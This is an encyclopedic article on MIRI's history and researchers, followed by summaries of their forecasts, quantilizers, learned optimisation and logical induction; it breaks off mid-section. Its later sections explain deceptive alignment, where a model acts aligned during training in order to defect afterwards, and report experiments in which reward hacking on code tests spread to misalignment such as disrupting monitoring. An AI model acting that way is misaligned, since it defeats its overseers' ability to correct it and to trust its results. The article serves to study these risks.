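# Researchers of the Singularity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2000 to 2026

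## The institute and its researchers: posts and dates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI systems smarter than people. It employed many of the first people paid to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. At first the founders wanted to build AI themselves. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the mission in the early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 the founders launched a programming language, Flare, to help do this. They cancelled Flare in 2003.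 In a short history of itself, MIRI says it shifted from speeding up AI to aligning it between 2000 and 2003.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put much of its effort into strategy and into building a community through a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and, from 2009, the website LessWrong. In 2013 it cut back its outreach and turned to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what reasoning, choice and goals are for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) estimated that it spent roughly six hours on research for every hour on outreach. In 2017 it began a second line of research, which involved more engineering and which it kept mostly private. By December 2020 its leaders had found progress too slow and wanted to change course. They chose public communication and policy, a shift that MIRI dates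 to summer 2023 in a job advertisement. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that the staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI projects for a very long time. By June 2026 its writers were publishing AI news seven days a week, and its leaders were arguing in the press and on television for a global halt (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

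### The posts

A research fellow is a paid researcher on the institute's staff. In the 2016 session Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, described the post as full-time and permanent, like a faculty job. An assistant research fellow was closer to a postdoc, with a fixed term of one or two years. Ryan Carey became one in mid-2016.

Research associates are outside researchers affiliated with the institute but not on its full-time staff. The Singularity Institute paid them no salary, though it might pay for a trip to a conference. Visiting fellows were short-term guests in a programme that the Singularity Institute began in 2009. They typically received lodging, meals and, if necessary, air fare.

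Several people did research at the institute for months or years before they had a salary there. The dates below are for paid posts, except in the rows for associates. They come from announcements by the institute or statements by the researchers where these exist, and otherwise mostly from the Timelines chronology. "On staff page" means only that the institute's staff page listed the person.

| Name | Post | Start | End | Main subject |
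|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2000–2012** | | | | |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | co-founder, senior research fellow | July 2000 | still there in 2026 | alignment, decision theory |
| Ben Goertzel | director of research | 2007 | 2010 | OpenCog, a project to build general AI |
| Anna Salamon | full-time employee | by February 2011 | unknown | forecasting, academic outreach |
| Peter de Blanc | research fellow | by February 2011 | unknown | literature on general AI |
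| Steve Rayhawk | title unknown | by February 2011 | unknown | literature on general AI |
| Carl Shulman | researcher | late summer 2011 | unknown | AI strategy |
| Luke Muehlhauser | researcher; executive director from November 2011 | late summer 2011 | mid-2015 | strategy, research planning |
| **2013–2017** | | | | |
| Benya (Benja) Fallenstein | research fellow | March 2014 | unknown; on staff page, March 2026 | self-reference, logical uncertainty |
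| Nate Soares | research fellow; executive director from June 2015; president by April 2024 | March 2014 | still there in 2026 | agent foundations |
| Patrick LaVictoire | research fellow | March 2015 | by July 2017 | agent foundations, machine learning |
| Jessica Taylor | research fellow | 1 August 2015 | by July 2017 | alignment of machine learning systems |
| Andrew Critch | research fellow | 1 September 2015 | 2017 | logical uncertainty |
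| Scott Garrabrant | research fellow | December 2015 | probably June 2024 | logical uncertainty, theory of agency |
| Abram Demski | research fellow | probably 2017 | probably June 2024 | agent foundations |
| Sam Eisenstat | research fellow | April 2017 | unknown; on staff page, March 2026 | logical uncertainty, decision theory |
| Marcello Herreshoff | research fellow | April 2017 | unknown | logical uncertainty, reflective agents |
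| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | researcher | June 2017 | unknown; off staff page by March 2026 | foundations of rational agency |
| **2018–2022** | | | | |
| Edward Kmett | researcher | August 2018 | unknown | programming languages |
| Evan Hubinger | research fellow | November 2019 | about January 2023 | learned optimisation |
| **Associates** | | | | |
| Stuart Armstrong | research associate | unknown | unknown; on staff page, December 2024 | AI risk |
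| Vanessa Kosoy | research associate | by December 2019 | unknown; on staff page, December 2024 | learning theory |
| Ramana Kumar | research associate | by December 2019 | unknown | alignment without models of humans |
| **Technical governance** | | | | |
| Peter Barnett | researcher | December 2022 | on staff page, March 2026 | AI evaluations in regulation |
| Lisa Thiergart | research manager, then team lead | summer 2023 | unknown; no longer lead | AI security, verification |
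| Aaron Scher | researcher | July 2024 | still there in 2026 | verifying international agreements |
| David Abecassis | researcher | unknown | on staff page, March 2026 | strategy towards frontier AI |
| Naci Cankaya | researcher | by March 2026 | on staff page, March 2026 | technical governance |

Logical uncertainty, which appears several times in the last column, is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but nobody has yet had time to compute or prove. Learned optimisation occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its makers intended.

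### Guests and volunteers, 2000–2012

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Singularity Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and hoped that a book about rationality would attract them. The book probably became the long series of blog posts from which LessWrong grew. Many of the later visiting fellows first came across the Singularity Institute on that site, so the writing did attract recruits, though not quite as planned. Goertzel was an exception. The post of research director was tied to OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010 after the Singularity Institute had lost interest in the project.

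The fellows programme grew out of summer internships. Fifteen LessWrong readers spent part of the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, and after that guests came on a rolling basis. A short email was enough to apply. According to notes from a February 2011 interview by Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with the programme's manager, Jasen Murray, and others, the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000. The other two full-time employees, Michael Vassar and Amy Willey, were president and chief operating officer. De Blanc and Rayhawk got room and board plus $1,500 a month. These rough figures from the interview suggest a paid research staff of about four, two of them on a stipend.

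In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled not feeling special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow until Louie Helm, a volunteer, argued otherwise over Skype. Muehlhauser began an internship in April 2011, moved to a research post at the end of the summer, and was executive director by November. The promotion left the small research team with one fewer member. Muehlhauser guessed at the time that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had yet written up.

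### Workshops and the agent foundations team, 2012–2017

The first research workshop, a week on logic, probability and reflection, ran from 11 to 18 November 2012. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász (a Google engineer) and Paul Christiano attended. Five more workshops followed in 2013, which let the institute see people work on its open problems before it offered anyone a job. Fallenstein attended four of them. Soares, then at Google, worked through much of the institute's course list, attended the December 2013 workshop and received a job offer soon afterwards, according to Soares's account in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*.

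MIRI (2014) announced the hiring of Fallenstein and Soares on 13 March 2014. At a party for supporters, Muehlhauser (2014) called them the start of the institute's "Friendly AI team" (Friendly AI is the older name for aligned AI). Neither attended. Fallenstein was still in the UK and Soares in Seattle, so March 2014 is when they were hired, but not necessarily when they started work.

The team doubled in 2015. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) gives exact dates for most of the arrivals. LaVictoire, a mathematician with experience in applied machine learning, joined in March. Taylor joined on 1 August, after a master's degree at Stanford and many months of spare-time work with the institute. Critch, who had a background in mathematics and algorithmic trading, joined on 1 September. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) counted Critch as the fifth research fellow.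 Soares, by then director, was no longer included in that count.

Garrabrant came to the institute through a new route, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had started inside the Singularity Institute, ran the first program over three weeks in July 2015. Garrabrant stood out there, kept posting results on the institute's research forum, and joined full-time in December after finishing a PhD at UCLA (MIRI, 2015).

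Hiring then slowed. In October 2016 Bourgon was aiming for a research team of 13 to 17 and had two people signed up, Demski and Bárász. In March 2017 MIRI made its next announcement, that Eisenstat and Herreshoff, both from Google, would start in the first two weeks of April. It described them as the start of the first wave of new research fellowships since 2015. If that was accurate, Demski had not yet started, so the table gives Demski's start date as "probably 2017". Benson-Tilsen, already a co-author of the institute's best-known mathematical paper, arrived in June. By 4 July LaVictoire and Taylor had left, Critch was on leave, and the institute had set aside most of the machine learning agenda that Taylor had led. Critch did not return to the post. The copy of Critch's website at Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* gives the dates at the institute as 2015 to 2017.

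### Programmers and private research, 2017–2020

At the end of 2017 the institute set out to hire around ten research staff in two years, and nearly did. MIRI (2019) reported eight additions and expected a ninth in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

Many of the newcomers were software engineers. Kmett was a prominent developer in Haskell, the programming language the institute used for much of its new work. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) introduced him along with James Payor, who had spent three years at a software startup. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and OpenAI. Blake Jones, who had a long career in operating systems, joined in July 2020 after a study fellowship that began in late 2019, according to MIRI (2020).

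In February 2018, the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality started a workshop series, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which led to most of the institute's hires and job trials in these years. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, with all expenses paid. There were eight in 2018 and eight in 2019, with ten more planned for 2020. The summer fellows programme continued alongside the workshops, mainly for mathematicians.

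It is hard to say much about what many of these people did, because the 2019 announcement names only about half of the 20 and most of their results stayed private. Kmett and Hubinger were exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger wrote that the institute had agreed that the agenda on learned optimisation was a reasonable exception to its rule of private research, and that publication would remain the default. Both are therefore much easier to trace than colleagues who may have done just as much.

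### The technical governance team, 2022–2026

Technical governance is research on how governments could specify, verify and enforce limits on AI development. Thiergart joined the institute as research manager in summer 2023 and founded its technical governance team in February 2024. In April 2024 the team still consisted of Thiergart and Barnett, who hoped it would have five to eight people by the end of the year. Barnett had joined the institute in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and later moved to technical governance.

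Scher joined in July 2024 to work on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Abecassis, formerly lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics*, studies strategies for dealing with the most advanced AI systems. MIRI lists Thiergart as former research lead on the team's page but gives no date for the change.

All four had been through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that is separate from the institute. Thiergart mentored Abecassis there. Ten years earlier the institute had to find and train nearly all of its own candidates, but by the 2020s others in the field did some of that work. The institute has since opened its own route for candidates again. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for a mostly remote eight-week fellowship in early 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week.

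The most recent roster is a copy of the institute's staff page, dated 20 March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Team*. Besides Abecassis and Barnett, it lists Cankaya as a technical governance researcher and Brian Abeyta as "researcher". The web addresses of Cankaya's and Abeyta's photographs contain the date March 2026, so both were probably new. Scher was still there later in the year. MIRI's updates page has a piece by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf.

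### Gaps and errors in the records

The spelling of some researchers' names varies between sources. Fallenstein's first name appears as Benja in the announcements of 2014 and 2015 and as Benya from 2016 on, so a search for one spelling misses records that use the other. Karnofsky's notes misspell Salamon as "Salomon".

Muehlhauser said that the Singularity Institute hired Shulman as a researcher at the end of summer 2011, after "lots of volunteer work" that included several papers. Shulman was probably volunteering in February 2011, when Karnofsky's notes mention Shulman and Salamon trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications but don't list Shulman as a full-time employee. It is unclear when the unpaid work began.

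A researcher whose hiring was announced may never have started, or may have started months earlier. In August 2015 the institute announced Bárász as a new full-time researcher starting that autumn. In December it added a note that Bárász had deferred until 2016, and in October 2016 Bourgon still described Bárász as signed on to join. It is unknown whether Bárász ever took up the post, so the table omits Bárász. Kmett joined in August 2018, according to the Timelines chronology, but the news came out at the end of November.

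Hubinger's résumé lists a degree at Harvey Mudd College until May 2019, an internship at OpenAI from June to September, and a research fellowship at the institute from November. The institute's list of recent hires that December fits the November date. Some aggregator sites say Hubinger joined in January 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the résumé. The résumé presumably contains at least one error, however, because it lists internships at both the institute and Google from May to August 2017.

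Staff pages are the weakest evidence for posts and dates. The agent foundations team left the institute in June 2024, but six months later MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Fallenstein as full-time research staff. Some of the text was much older. Garrabrant's entry mentioned no work after 2016, although Garrabrant had presented a new theory in 2021. The page also described its list as "non-exhaustive", so a missing name doesn't show that someone wasn't on the staff.

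The March 2026 version of the page no longer includes Demski and Benson-Tilsen in its alphabetical list. It still includes Eisenstat and Fallenstein, both with only the title "Research". New colleagues were being added to the page that month, so Eisenstat and Fallenstein probably still had posts at the institute, but confirming this would take a statement from either of them or from the institute.

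## Forecasts, arguments and experiments: Salamon, Shulman, Taylor and Hubinger

The institute's researchers wrote about advanced AI for years before anyone had systems to test their ideas on. Around 2010, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman tried to estimate how likely human-level AI was and how fast it would improve once it existed. Jessica Taylor later designed an agent that would do limited damage if its makers gave it a flawed goal, and Evan Hubinger described how training could give a model a goal that nobody chose.

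### The case for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for a chain of events in which AI about as capable as people leads fairly quickly to AI far more capable than all of humanity. In an extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed to set out the assumptions that would make this plausible, the evidence for them and why it matters. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser developed the material into a book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which defends three claims.

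The first claim is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Salamon and Muehlhauser didn't trust expert forecasts much, so they listed things that could speed AI up (cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience) or slow it down (such as an end to hardware progress or a social collapse). They concluded that nobody could justify great confidence in either an early date or a very late one.

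The second claim is that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI. The evidence is a comparison between software and brains. A program can run on more or faster hardware, its owner can copy it in minutes, and programmers or the program itself can edit it. The third claim is that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. This rests on the conceptual argument that an AI could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off, and that human values are hard to write down precisely. Of the claims, this one had the least data behind it in 2012.

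### Does human evolution show that AI is feasible?

One popular argument for the first claim is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so competent engineers should be able to do it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both made versions of it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) questioned this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. The people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation makes this observation, however hard the process was, so it isn't clear that the observation is evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

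Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom used a thought experiment to compare two approaches. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms and tails only 1% of people, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101.
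- The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. The room number cancels this out and you end up at even odds.

Applied to evolution, self-sampling supports the sceptic, because everyone in the comparison group comes from a planet where intelligence arose. Someone who starts out thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely, and then applies self-indication, will conclude that easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, since it would produce that many times more observers like us. A believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured hardness by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom granted that it may seem objectionable to conclude so much while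 relying so little on observation. Self-indication also implies certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one starts by giving that idea any nonzero probability.

Readers who prefer self-sampling need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom looked to abilities that evolved more than once, because our existence doesn't require them to have evolved a second time. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately. This counts against some ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but it leaves others open. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once as far as anyone knows. Octopus brains may also work in a way that doesn't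 scale up to human ability. And nobody can observe a second species reaching the human level, perhaps because the first one to do so takes over the niche.

Engineers might instead rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year. The best supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Hardware was improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so another century of progress would only just approach the bottom of the range. (The paper's inputs seem to give a lower end nearer 10³⁴, which makes the gap wider.) Shortcuts might reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, and Shulman and Bostrom had no good way to tell which.

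They settled on a modest version of the original argument. Under self-sampling, the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to produce, but it rules out enough specific obstacles that it should still raise one's confidence in human-level AI somewhat.

### Late software and spare hardware

Shulman's other paper from this period, written with the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, is about what happens just after human-level AI arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from the common forecast that hardware as powerful as a brain will be cheap within a few decades and the software will follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg presented the argument at a conference in Munich in October 2010, and Sandberg summarised it the next day.

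Critics usually dispute the inference from better hardware to better software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, agreed that the link was often weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable jump in machine intelligence. A plausible reason is that research has serial bottlenecks, where each insight depends on the one before. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years.

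But a long delay in the software is also dangerous, because hardware gets cheaper in the meantime and the first project to build a human-level AI could run many copies of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that computing costs halve every two years and that a project can just afford the hardware for one human-level AI today. If the software is ready now, the project runs one copy. If the software arrives in ten years, costs will have halved five times, and the same money buys enough hardware to run 2⁵ = 32 copies at once. After twenty years, it would be 1,024. The project could also use the hardware to run fewer copies faster.

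So someone optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, limited by hardware growth. A pessimist should expect a late and sudden one, with less warning and stronger incentives to cut corners on safety. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

The argument is good within limits, but its two halves are in some tension. If research has serial bottlenecks, then 32 copies won't do AI research 32 times as fast, for the same reason that 10,000 people don't replace a decade of work. Faster copies would help more than extra ones, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

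### How the forecasts look in 2026

Salamon and Muehlhauser's first claim looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2012. General-purpose models now do expert-level work in much of mathematics and programming, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which abilities they still lack.

This success doesn't settle who was right about evolution. Engineers trained neural networks on an enormous amount of human writing, with much less computing power than Shulman and Bostrom's simulation of natural selection would need. The models learned from the output of minds that had already evolved, so they could be fairly easy to build even if those minds were very unlikely to evolve.

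Events have been closer to Shulman and Sandberg's early scenario than to their late one. The leading companies spend about as much on computing as they can afford, and AI abilities have grown along with hardware and algorithms over many years. However, Sandberg had assumed that this scenario would leave little spare computing for more copies of the first human-level AI, which was probably wrong, because training a modern model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose, again as a toy example, that a training run lasts three months and uses as much computing as 100,000 copies of the finished model would use in the same time. Then the developer can run 100,000 copies on the day training ends, even if the software didn't lag behind the hardware.

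Salamon's second claim is still in dispute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought (2025) estimated a probability of about 60% that AI systems improving AI software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rest on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. Rapid progress since then is some evidence against general scepticism about AI, but the 2012 list of software's advantages over brains doesn't settle the narrower question of whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

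### Quantilizers and the 2016 agenda

If AI becomes very capable and its makers get the goal slightly wrong, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will find actions that score well but go against its makers' wishes. Taylor gave the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's answer was the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced to the institute's readers.

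A quantilizer needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the programmed goal and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original weights. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour.

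This bounds the expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Every action that remains becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was before, provided harm is never negative.

In an example with invented numbers, one in 1,000 ordinary actions causes $1 million of damage and the rest cause none, so the expected cost of an ordinary action is $1,000. In the worst case, all the harmful actions score well and land in the top tenth, where they make up one in 100. The quantilizer's expected cost is then $10,000. An agent that maximises its score could choose a harmful action every time, at a cost of $1 million each. According to *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest possible score when no action may become more than a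 given number of times likelier than usual.

An old objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, provided that people in its distribution rarely do it. Its safety therefore depends heavily on the distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already risky, ten times that risk may be intolerable.

MIRI also reported that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, probably because the increases in probability multiply with each choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1, some sequences become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they would ordinarily be, so the bound gives little protection against a harmful plan with many steps. The bound is more useful for single choices. A common technique with language models has the same kind of guarantee. When a model drafts n answers and a scoring program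 picks the best, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was in a single draft.

In 2016 Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", an agenda of eight problems that they thought researchers could study in systems like those that existed then. One was how to make a system notice when its training examples leave the right answer open. Another was how an overseer could judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. The quantilizer was a first attempt at a third, "mild optimisation", which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes.

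The agenda lasted about a year. By July 2017 Yudkowsky was the only one of the four people who wrote it still working at the institute. The loss of staff is enough to explain why the institute set most of the agenda aside, so that decision is not evidence that the problems were bad ones. One of them, overseeing more capable systems, later became a large field at AI companies.

### Learned optimisation

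Taylor's work assumes that the programmed goal is the one the agent pursues. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The institute supported the research, and Scott Garrabrant was one of the five authors. The paper came out a few months before Hubinger joined the staff.

Training searches for settings of a neural network's parameters that score well on what the paper calls the base objective. The resulting network may just be a collection of useful habits, or it may run a search of its own, comparing possible plans by an internal standard. This standard is the learned objective, which the paper calls the "mesa-objective". Nobody writes it down, and training selects for it only because it led to good scores in training.

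Hubinger and colleagues explained the worst case with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The first two runs are training, in which any wrong move leads to a correction that replaces the robot's objective with the base objective. After training, its parameters are fixed. In the example, the robot has a model of all this. If it goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. The plan that best serves the wrong objective therefore looks perfect throughout training. They called this deceptive alignment.

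"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's learned objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, since otherwise the model has no reason to give up anything now. The model must represent that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of correction to end. A model that can't tell training from deployment might still sometimes defect, gambling that it has been deployed.

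Training might produce a model that searches mainly because, across a great many different situations, learning to search for an answer may take less effort than learning a separate habit for each one. The paper has a simple model of this, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose training supplies 1,000 units of effort, and each unit of search ability takes 50 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, putting all the effort into habits gives 100 units of help in each, while putting it all into search gives 20. With 100 kinds, habits give only 10 units in each and search still gives 20. In this example, search gives more help once there are more than 50 kinds.

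The argument for expecting deception in particular is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that many more objectives fit the training data by accident than fit it for the right reason, and that a model which already represents the base objective comes under little further pressure to adopt it. But a deceptive model has to use computation to watch for a chance to defect, while an honest model could use that computation on the task, so training might favour the honest one. They called the analysis speculative and said it was unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. This matters because a language model could consistently behave badly without any search that researchers could identify.

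### Experiments on models that cheat

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected that producing learned optimisation in the systems of the time would require an artificial setup. Most later experiments have been artificial to some degree. Several groups have trained or prompted language models to behave well when they appear to be observed and differently at other times, and studied whether further training removes the behaviour.

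In 2025 a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger, who had moved there from the institute, studied reward hacking. In this more ordinary failure, a model gets a high score in training by cheating, for instance by tricking the tests meant to check its code. The team reported that models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the finding, using a simple open-source environment built to lead models to cheat during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The researchers ran the training four or five times in each condition, then tested the resulting models for other kinds of misalignment. Without countermeasures, cheating increased misalignment. Training in environments designed to be robust against cheating reduced misalignment, as did "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions tell the model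 that cheating is acceptable.

The team then tried to get the benefit of inoculation by training models on synthetic documents meant to implant a belief that would stop the misalignment from spreading. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the belief, but cheating still made them more misaligned. The documents also raised misalignment before any cheating began, mainly on a test of whether a model would disrupt its monitoring. Inoculation prompting still worked on these models.

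These results support the 2019 argument that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, which Hubinger and colleagues had made on theoretical grounds. In the 2019 paper's terms, reward hacking starts as a different problem, because a model that fools the tests is doing well on the base objective as the programmers wrote it, and the fault lies in what they wrote. The spread to other behaviour is more relevant, because a model can earn the reward for passing tests without disrupting monitoring. The success of inoculation prompting is also relevant, because it shows that models can cheat for reward under two different instructions and come out with different tendencies.

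The experiments provide much less evidence about deceptive alignment. Researchers who design an environment to make cheating easy can show that a certain kind of training is enough to cause a certain kind of misbehaviour, and can compare remedies, but they can't infer how often the misbehaviour occurs in training that wasn't designed to produce it. Scores on behavioural tests also don't show whether a model contains an internal search or has an objective that extends past its next update. A failed attempt to produce deception would be equally hard to interpret, because the model might have lacked one of the three conditions for it.

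Visible cheating seems to be declining. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training is a much more likely explanation than deception. But a deceptively aligned model would also stop cheating wherever it expected to be caught, so researchers will need evidence from inside the models to rule out deceptive alignment.

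## Mathematical results: logical induction and agent foundations

In December 2014 the institute published a research agenda and announced six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the agenda, which the institute retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016 to distinguish it from Jessica Taylor's agenda on machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda lists problems rather than results, and most of the mathematics below grew out of it.

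### Two assumptions about ideal reasoners

Standard theories of probability and choice describe a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem with this assumption by describing a box that contains a complicated machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that someone who has the complete plans knows where the ball will come out, even if working through them would take a year. Real reasoners nearly always have some logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what they know, for instance when they wonder what a piece of software will do.

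The standard theories also put the reasoner outside the world. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it predicts, and must be smaller than that world.

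It is hard to define a good choice for an agent that is a deterministic program. The agent compares what would happen if it took each action, but it only ever takes one of them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this comparison can fail, using a program that can take either $5 or $10 and is meant to get as much money as possible. The program searches for proofs about what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

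One statement the program could try to prove is "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, and the program doesn't take the $10. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any statement with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

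Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein pointed to work by Mihály Bárász and others on programs that can read each other's source code and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some of the programs cooperate by proving things about their opponent, and no opponent can take advantage of them.

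### Logical induction

The institute made the most progress on logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of π. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Taylor proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet.

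The standard is defined in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price of the share, so a probability of 40% means a price of 40 cents, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at that price. Every day a slow process of deduction adds some proved statements to a list, and the reasoner sets new prices.

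A trader is a strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day based on the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute the orders for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

The definition also needs a way to value shares in statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It uses every assignment W of "true" and "false" to all statements that respects the basic rules of logic (for example, "not A" is false when A is true) and agrees with everything proved by day n. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the trader's daily trades, including the cash paid or received, then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what the trader would be worth on day n if W were correct. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable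 trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

Suppose that a statement costs $0.40 and its negation $0.50, day after day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for $0.90. Exactly one of the two must be true, so the pair is worth $1.00 and the trader gains $0.10 without risk, even if neither statement is ever proved. After 1,000 days the gain is $100, and it keeps growing, so the market is exploitable. If the market corrects these prices after one week, it may still meet the criterion, because the trader's gain stops at $0.70.

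Traders may also take some risk. If a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50 and the proof arrives on day 30, a trader who buys one share a day could have lost at most $15 before then. After that, the trader gains $0.50 a day.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that, for any deductive process, a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it by constructing such a program.

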